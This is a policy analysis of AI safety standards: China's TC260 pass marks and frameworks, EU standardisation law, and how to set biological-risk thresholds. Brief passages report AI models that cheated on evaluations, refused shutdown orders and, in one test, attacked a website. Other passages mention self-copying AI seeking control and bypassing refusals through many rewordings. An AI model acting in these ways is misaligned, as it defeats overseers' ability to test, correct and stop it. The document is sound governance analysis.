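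Working group WG9 handles AI safety, and its members vote on whether drafts are ready for public comment. In July 2026 they voted on six drafts about AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services, according to Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026).

Chinese standards differ in legal force. Mandatory national standards, marked GB, bind every company within their scope, and products that fail them cannot legally be sold. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are formally voluntary, and guidance standards, marked GB/Z, are advisory. TC260 also issues its own technical documents, which are not national standards.

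Officials can make a voluntary standard mandatory. In June 2026 the market regulator published seven standards on how AI agents identify themselves and work together. They are voluntary guidance documents (GB/Z), but the regulator plans to make the ones on identity codes mandatory in due course, according to etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026).

### A standard with pass marks

In July 2023 the CAC and six other state bodies issued binding Interim Measures on generative AI. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures do not explain how to do the assessment, so TC260 did in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes this document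 as supporting the measures. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. Its official text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the main numbers from TC260-003.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
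| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

"Clean" means free of 31 listed risks. The provider must refresh its question banks at least monthly and update a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords weekly.

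The two refusal tests are well designed because a company can't pass both by having its model refuse everything or answer everything. A limit on help with biological weapons would need something similar, or developers could meet it by having their models refuse ordinary questions from biologists.

All six pass marks were requirements in the 2024 document. The 2025 standard keeps only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers in its main text and moves the others to an appendix of reference methods. The 2024 document also had providers take measures such as suspending a user who entered banned material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose how many times trigger such measures.

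### How regulators use the results

Under TC260-003, a provider may assess itself or hire an outside organisation. It marks every clause "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. The provider's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal review sign the report, which the provider submits with its filing.

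A filing does not automatically fail if the company misses a pass mark. The company can show that a different measure achieves the same effect, or explain how it will meet the requirement later, and the report's conclusion is then that the company partially meets the requirements. Neither document specifies how far short a company may fall, so the officials who handle the filing decide. These rules resemble the EU's, which let a company prove compliance without following a standard, but in practice a Chinese company has much less room to argue because the agency it has to persuade supervises the committee that chose the pass marks.

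However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced. The introduction to its English translation of the 2025 standard cites fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models.

The provider also writes its own question bank, subject to minimum sizes, which gives it some influence over its score. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a banned answer to 16% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. If half the bank is hard, the model scores 91% and passes. If three quarters is hard, it scores 87.5% and fails. Regulators and outside testers can use the standard too, and they could write harder questions, but the committee's 90% pass mark means little until somebody specifies how hard the questions must be.

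### The political rules behind the numbers

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first covers eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the national image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights such as defamation, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

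The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 on each of the other risks. A provider can therefore test its model with more than twice as many questions on harm to the national image as on invasion of privacy or grossly inaccurate medical information.

The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that declined to discuss politics could fail this test, so a company has to train it to discuss politics acceptably. The 2024 document also required providers to guide their models towards "positive" content.

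TC260 took these categories of illegal and unhealthy information from the state's rules on online content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the draft's prohibitions generally matched those rules and were sometimes more detailed. The committee therefore wrote a test for harms the state had decided on, much as EU legislators once chose a child's tolerable dose of lead and left a committee to set the limit for toys.

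However, the committee also chose how much banned content to tolerate, which is a judgement about risk. The published standard contains no reason for accepting 10% bad answers instead of 5% or 20%. The choice does limited damage here, because a single answer that harms the national image does not cause deaths.

### Why these pass marks would not stop a catastrophe

If TC260 added help with biological weapons as a 32nd risk, with the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions would include about ten on that risk. A model that gave dangerous help in all ten answers and answered everything else perfectly would score 99%, well above the 90% pass mark. Averaging over many harms works only if the harms are similar in size.

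The committee could set a separate pass mark for weapons, but the existing 95% refusal rate would be far too low. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who tried 20 different wordings would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether the model's answers would help a novice make a weapon.

In its general provisions, TC260-003 advised providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as AI that writes malware or creates biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or number to this advice. The 2025 standard, which deals mainly with services that can influence public opinion, omits the advice. No clause names biological weapons, though a request for help with a weapon might still count as terrorist content or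 as an "obviously extreme" question that the model has to refuse.

The standard also covers services to the public, not the models themselves. Chinese developers publish many models that anyone can download, and no Chinese filing would cover a person abroad who removed the refusals from one.

### The safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

TC260 deals with catastrophic risk in a separate, non-binding series, the AI Safety Governance Framework. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already listed the danger that AI would make it much easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also raised the possibility that a future system would copy itself and try to take control from people.

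China's national computer emergency centre led the drafting of the second edition of the AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Sheehan and Singer found that it covered catastrophic risk much more fully than the first edition. Its drafters warned that extremists might use AI to learn about weapons, and proposed that developers keep sensitive material on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. To guard against loss of control, they wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, and they proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

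No threshold triggers these safeguards. The second edition introduces a scheme for grading AI risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, which may include numerical thresholds. How widely a system is used is a better measure of misinformation risk than of weapons risk, since a model with a few hundred users could still help one of them plan an attack.

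TC260 released the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, mentions updated risk categories and improved safeguards. The fullest account outside China is a Korean column, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, which describes five risk levels, detailed rules for each industry, and a discussion of models that have cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down. Neither account mentions a numerical limit on any catastrophic capability. But a five-level scale needs boundaries, so whoever defines the top level in a later standard will in effect set a threshold.

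According to the column, the third edition also treats the disruption of supply chains by some countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, and includes respect for national sovereignty among its principles for trustworthy AI. China has a real interest in both, but they are matters of trade and foreign policy, which readers have to separate from the engineering advice in the same document.

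### A mandatory standard for agents

The most important Chinese standard in development may be the first mandatory one on the safety of AI agents, which the Standardization Administration approved as a project in July 2026. China Mobile, a state institute and the computer emergency centre are leading the drafting, and the CAC is in charge. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a telecommunications newspaper article, lists the risks as leaked information, agents that exceed their permissions, misused tools and agents that drift from what their users intended. The drafters aim to turn the state's "red lines" into requirements that a laboratory can test, and the standard is meant to provide a legal basis for supervision and market access.

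Several of those risks are close to loss of control, so this standard could become the first anywhere to set a binding test for it. But the standard covers agents that companies offer to the public, so it would apparently not apply to a Chinese company's internal tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in such a test, at OpenAI.

China also promotes its work abroad. In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 on common subjects such as data governance and 49 for particular sectors. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) repeats the regulator's description of them as a contribution to "global public goods". The figure does not show how much influence China had over each text, because an international committee can rewrite a proposal before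 adopting it.

### TC260 compared with the European and international bodies

| | TC260 | CEN and CENELEC | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions | The CAC or another state body | The European Commission, for harmonised standards | National standards bodies |
| Who drafts | State institutes, universities and companies | Experts who join through national bodies | Experts whom national bodies appoint |
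| Who can object | Members, by vote; the public, by comment | National bodies; the public, by comment; member states and the European Parliament after citation | National bodies, by vote or appeal |
| Speed | 21 months from the Interim Measures to GB/T 45654-2025 | Just over three years for EN 18286 | Usually several years |
| Public access | Free online | On sale, with free reading of some cited standards | On sale |
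| Who answers for the result | The CAC, to the party leadership | The two bodies for the text, the Commission for the citation | The two bodies, to their members |

TC260 does better on speed and access. Providers had a usable document less than eight months after the Interim Measures. Anyone can download the standard, although it only appeared on the committee's website two months after its official issue.

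The Chinese system is also more open than JTC 21 about who did the drafting. GB/T 45654-2025 begins with the names of 41 organisations, including Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud companies, Baidu and DeepSeek, and more than 80 individuals. Corporate Europe Observatory has been asking the European Commission to publish similar information. Judging by their names, 23 of the organisations (56%) are companies, eight are universities and ten are state institutes or laboratories. Corporate Europe Observatory found almost exactly the same share of companies in JTC 21. One of the state institutes belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The list includes no trade union, consumer association or independent charity.

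### The defence of the Chinese model

Chinese scholars and officials defend the system mainly by pointing to what it protects. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework's aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He called this a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025), and said the framework was meant to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, regards the attention to extreme risks as one of the second edition's most important changes, according to Sheehan and Singer. Both men have inside knowledge but are not independent, since Hong is listed as a drafter of TC260-003 and Wang as a drafter of the 2025 standard.

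In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the third edition of the framework as evidence that China takes both development and safety seriously. He also argued that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

The best argument for the model is that it provides clear responsibility and continuity. A public authority decides which harms count and engineers turn its decision into a test, so everyone knows whom to blame if the test is too weak. All three editions of the framework have kept the same basic structure, whereas American guidance on catastrophic misuse stalled after a change of president. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States will with NIST's. They also report that some Chinese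 policy experts hope standards and evaluations, which are easy to revise, will make heavier regulation unnecessary.

However, this continuity comes from the absence of competitive elections, which are Scharpf's main safeguard of output legitimacy. The system's input legitimacy is weaker still. People can comment on drafts, but the public has no organised representative among the drafters, and anyone who publicly objected to the political categories would risk being accused of the conduct those categories prohibit. Its throughput legitimacy is mixed. Drafts are published, authors are named and the numbers are clear, but the standard includes no reasons for those numbers.

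The standards' effects are hard to judge from outside. The pass marks may well lead Chinese chatbots to produce less banned content, but a company's own score is poor evidence of this. Sheehan and Singer write that controlling political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. They see the new attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for larger risks, but think China's evaluations of those risks still lag behind America's.

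If TC260 put the invented 10-point limit into a mandatory standard, a Chinese developer could not choose another way to comply, and the CAC could tighten the limit without persuading 34 national bodies. An epidemiologist who thought the limit too lax could comment during the consultation. If the CAC ignored her comment, she could not ask a court to strike down the limit, because Chinese courts do not accept direct suits against rules of general application. The Dutch foundation that objected to the tar test eventually lost, but for eight years it forced a regulator, a ministry and two tobacco companies to defend the test in public.

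## Dividing the decision between public authorities and standards bodies

China's Cyberspace Administration could choose every part of a biological-risk threshold, but the people exposed to the risk could not contest any of it in court. A country whose officials answer to voters and judges can divide the choices between public authorities and standards bodies, provided the public knows which body made each one. The table shows such a division for a general-purpose model that might help a novice make a biological weapon.

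| Part | Who should decide | Main reason | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm that counts | The legislature | Voters can remove the people who decide which deaths justify restricting a product | The definition is too vague to apply, or fits only the last disaster |
| The acceptable probability | The legislature | No experiment can show that a figure is right | Politicians avoid naming a figure |
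| The capability that signals it | A regulator | The choice depends on assumptions about attackers, some of them secret, that must be the same for every developer | The regulator picks whatever is easy to measure |
| The test | A standards body writes the method, and the regulator keeps the tasks | Laboratories can repeat a trial and settle disputes about it | The method loosens the limit and nobody notices |
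| The required safeguards | The regulator sets how well they must work, and the developer designs them | The developer knows its own model, and safeguards change too quickly for a rulebook | The developer tests them against feeble attackers |
| The trigger for revision | The legislature lists events that force a review, and the regulator carries it out | Companies that benefit from a lax limit have little reason to reopen it | Companies fail to report incidents |

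### Putting a probability in a statute

Legislators have a reason to avoid choosing the probability. After the first attack, newspapers would quote "one added attack in 1,000 years" and name everyone who voted for it.

A parliament can vote on an acceptable rate of catastrophe, as the Dutch parliament did for floods. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of the main dikes. Lawmakers aimed to ensure that nobody living behind the dikes has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, and engineers work out how strong each dike must be. These figures were easier to defend than one for AI would be, because the Dutch had long records of water levels and the people the dikes protect help pay for them.

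Article 51 of the AI Act provides a simpler precedent. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as highly capable, and so falls under the rules on systemic risk, unless its provider can show otherwise. The legislature set that figure and let the Commission change it, though Parliament or the member states' governments can veto a change within three months. A similar arrangement would suit the capability limit, which will need frequent revision. It would suit the acceptable probability less well, because EU judges might consider that an essential element, which only the legislature may decide.

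### From a probability to a pass mark

Suppose the legislature accepts one additional attack in 1,000 years from all models together. If, as assumed earlier, there are 200 attackers a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding unaided, a model may raise that chance to at most 1.5 in 100,000. The regulator therefore rules that no model may make a novice more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

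The standards body designs the trial. If 5% of novices succeed with only the internet, a model passes as long as no more than 7.5% succeed with its help, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. The invented 10-point limit would let the success rate triple to 15%. If real attackers' chances of success also tripled, there would be one added attack every 250 years, four times the risk the legislature accepted.

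With an easier task, which 20% of novices complete unaided, a 10-point increase raises the rate to 30%, or 1.5 times as high. So a 10-point limit could be four times too lax or exactly right, depending on how hard a task the committee chose. A request that specified only "10 points" would leave much of the decision to the committee.

The committee would also have a legitimate reason to prefer an easy task, because the trial would need fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rates from 5% to 7.5% at the usual significance level, it would need nearly 1,500 novices in each group, compared with about 300 for the same proportional rise from 20% to 30%. But an easy task may resemble weapon-making less, so the regulator has to approve the task as well as the ratio. It also has to publish its assumption that attackers gain as much as novices in a trial do, since the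 calculation depends on it.

Developers should not choose their own assumptions about attackers. A company with 5% of the market might expect 10 of the 200 attackers to use its model. It could then let the model raise each one's chance from 1 to 11 in 100,000 and still calculate one added attack in 1,000 years. If all 200 attackers noticed and switched to that model, there would be one added attack every 50 years. A single ratio for every model prevents this, at least for attackers who rely on one model at a time.

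### Keeping the number in public hands

The most useful step is to put the ratio in the standardisation request. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Commission decides what a requested standard must contain and when it is due, after member states' representatives have voted. The standards organisation then has a month to accept or refuse. If CEN accepted a request that fixed the ratio at 1.5 and then delivered a standard that allowed 3, officials could refuse to cite it without arguing about biology. CEN might turn the request down, but the Commission would then know early that it had to find another body to write the standard.

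If a committee adds a limit that nobody requested, the Commission can cite the standard with a restriction. In 2015, after a formal objection, it cited EN 474-1, the standard for excavators and other earth-moving machines, but excluded the clause on what the driver must be able to see. Manufacturers could rely on the rest of the standard, but they had to show in some other way that a driver would notice people near the machine. Excluding the 10-point clause in the same way would remove a bad limit without replacing it, so developers would go back to their own limits unless the regulator had set one.

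A member state or the European Parliament that starts a formal objection has to explain in detail why the standard does not meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. Article 55 contains no figure for acceptable risk, so experts would argue at length over whether a standard meets it. If the Act set acceptable risk at one attack in 1,000 years, the objector could make much of the case by comparing numbers. An objection also gives no immediate protection, because companies can generally rely on a cited standard until the Commission decides to restrict or withdraw the citation.

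A committee might also revise a limit after officials have approved it. The Commission therefore cites a specific dated edition, and a later edition has no legal effect until the Commission cites it too. By contrast, the Texas defence automatically follows NIST's latest version. The cited edition should also give dates for any other standards it refers to, or an ISO committee could change the test without the Commission's approval. With dated citations, though, an outdated test keeps its legal advantage until the Commission cites a better one. For AI, the Commission should give each citation an expiry date.

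Common specifications give public authorities the most control, because the Commission adopts the text itself. The EU already uses them for some blood tests. Specifications from 2022 require, for example, that a first-line HIV test give a negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected blood donors. American consumer law has a similar fallback, which lets the CPSC write its own rule if a voluntary standard does not adequately reduce a risk.

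Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Companies that follow them get the presumption of conformity, and those that do not must justify their own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, on which CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats, and member states' representatives vote on the draft.

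But the Commission can use Article 41 only after it has requested a standard, and only if one of four things has happened:

- no standards organisation accepted the request
- the standard missed its deadline
- the standard does not comply with the request
- the standard deals insufficiently with fundamental rights

The Commission can also adopt a common specification only if no cited standard covers the subject and none is expected within a reasonable time. It has never requested a standard on Article 55, so it could not adopt a common specification on biological risk today. In February 2026 it was not planning any common specifications for the high-risk rules either.

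The list of grounds does not include a lax limit. If the request gave no figure and the committee set a 10-point limit, the standard would comply with the request. The Commission could argue that the limit neglected the right to life, a fundamental right, but its case would be much simpler if the request had specified the ratio.

Many people in standardisation dislike common specifications. KAN published a critical assessment of them in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that copyright questions remain unresolved, which matters if officials want to reuse parts of existing standards. These are good reasons to prefer a committee's text for the trial method, but they have little bearing on the ratio, which is a single number and doesn't need a committee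 to draft it.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. According to Eunews, the proposal includes binding deadlines, performance indicators and a digital platform for monitoring progress, and the Commission expects businesses to save €300 million a year.

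Firm deadlines would make it clearer when the Commission may take the work back, since a missed deadline is one of the grounds in Article 41. They could also push a divided committee towards the text it can agree on fastest, which probably wouldn't include a number if the limit is contested. The Commission would avoid that problem by including the number in its request.

The Commission could also send requests to other standards organisations, after consulting CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, if a need is urgent or highly specialised. Testing the most capable AI models meets both conditions. Open-source groups support this option because many important software standards come from organisations that the EU does not formally recognise. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. A commentary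 from Greece, ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), calls this route perhaps the most important change.

Designating a specialised organisation to write the standard is the riskiest change for a catastrophic-risk threshold. The 2022 amendment, which has applied since July 2023, lets only national standards bodies accept a Commission request or adopt the resulting standard. Many specialised organisations have no national bodies among their members, and some consist mainly of companies. An association of AI developers might well know best how to run a biological trial. If the EU designated such an association, the Commission's request would have to set the limit, and people from outside the industry would have to approve the text.

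Another change would let interim documents support conformity while the full standard is still being prepared. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the president of SMEunited, an association of small firms, says that citing Technical Specifications, which currently carry no presumption of conformity, could bring that presumption sooner. If the law changed, the Commission, which is the right body to decide, could choose between rival 5-point and 10-point specifications and publish its reasons. But CEN can adopt a Technical Specification without a public enquiry, so the Commission would need to hold its own consultation before giving either text legal effect.

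The remaining changes mostly concern openness. Standards organisations would have to publish a list of everyone who helped develop each standard, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ. If the list also named their employers, it would settle much of the dispute between the Ombudsman and the Commission over JTC 21. National bodies would have to make participation cheaper for small firms. Online repositories would give free access to harmonised standards, in line with the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised, according to *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Gândul.

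Small firms' associations have mixed views of the proposal. SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation told EUbusiness that the cost of free access should not come out of the support for small firms' experts. They fear that the proposal would limit small firms' representatives to standards that the Commission has requested. They want common specifications and the new organisations used only as a last resort. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) repeated their call for stronger representation.

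The Commission describes common specifications as a targeted fallback, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ points out that a separate package of amendments, Omnibus IV, would create a different procedure for these specifications. None of the Commission's announced measures would require it to state an acceptable level of risk when it requests a safety standard. Parliament and the member states' governments, which still have to agree on the regulation, could add that requirement in one sentence.

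### Standards first or politics first

People who want standards bodies to work on frontier safety start from the fact that AI companies operate across borders. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Peter Cihon argued that international standards could spread good safety practice and build trust between rival developers and states. A statute could do this only within one country or bloc. CEN and CENELEC also see AI as central to their work, and warmly welcomed the Commission's yearly work programme, whose first priority includes AI (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). The German industry federation BDI wants to keep the main features of the European standardisation system. In its position paper *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), it credits the system with much of the single market's success and asks for targeted repairs.

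Supporters of the present system accept that too few outsiders take part. CEN and CENELEC (2025) said that they needed more small firms, civil society groups and academics, and that one of the biggest barriers was a lack of knowledge about standardisation. That explanation is convenient for them, since better education would not require them to change their procedures. In its evaluation, the Commission also blamed the length and cost of the work, which better education would not reduce.

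Others think that standards should follow political decisions. ANEC, the consumer organisation that takes part in JTC 21, accepts standards for technical details but opposes using them to define fundamental rights or ethical principles. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. A speaker from the European Disability Forum went further at a March 2026 hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, and said that an accountable body should develop harmonised standards, according to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

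In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a compromise in which standards would require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that the people affected by a system, rather than standards bodies or developers, could decide hard questions of value. This could work for software that ranks job applicants, because a works council can read the report and object. No local group can decide on behalf of everyone a pathogen might reach, so for biological risk the report would have to go to a public authority with the power to act on it.

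Advocates and critics of standards bodies mostly agree that experts should write the test. They disagree more about what to do while legislatures do nothing. Advocates can fairly point out that developers have been setting their own limits since 2023, and that a committee's limit, backed by several countries, might be stricter and would at least apply to more than one company. Critics reply that a committee's limit would give politicians an excuse to do nothing and would be hard to change once cited. The critics have the stronger case once a standard carries a presumption of conformity, but the advocates do when the standard is voluntary, because a regulator or court can then ignore a weak limit.

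There is also a technical objection to dividing the work at all. If the difficulty of a task can make a limit four times laxer, the body that writes the test helps set the limit. The regulator can reduce this influence by checking the committee's choices against the ratio, but only if it employs people who understand such trials. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million suggests that governments do not yet take the cost of employing them seriously.

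Standards bodies could write a method for reporting the ratio of novices' success rate with a model to their success rate without it, without setting a limit on that ratio. If novices succeeded 1.2 times as often with one developer's model and three times as often with another's, on tasks of the same difficulty, both developers would have to publish those ratios. Regulators could compare them before any legislature had chosen a limit. The new INCITS project on frontier AI in the United States could begin with such a method.
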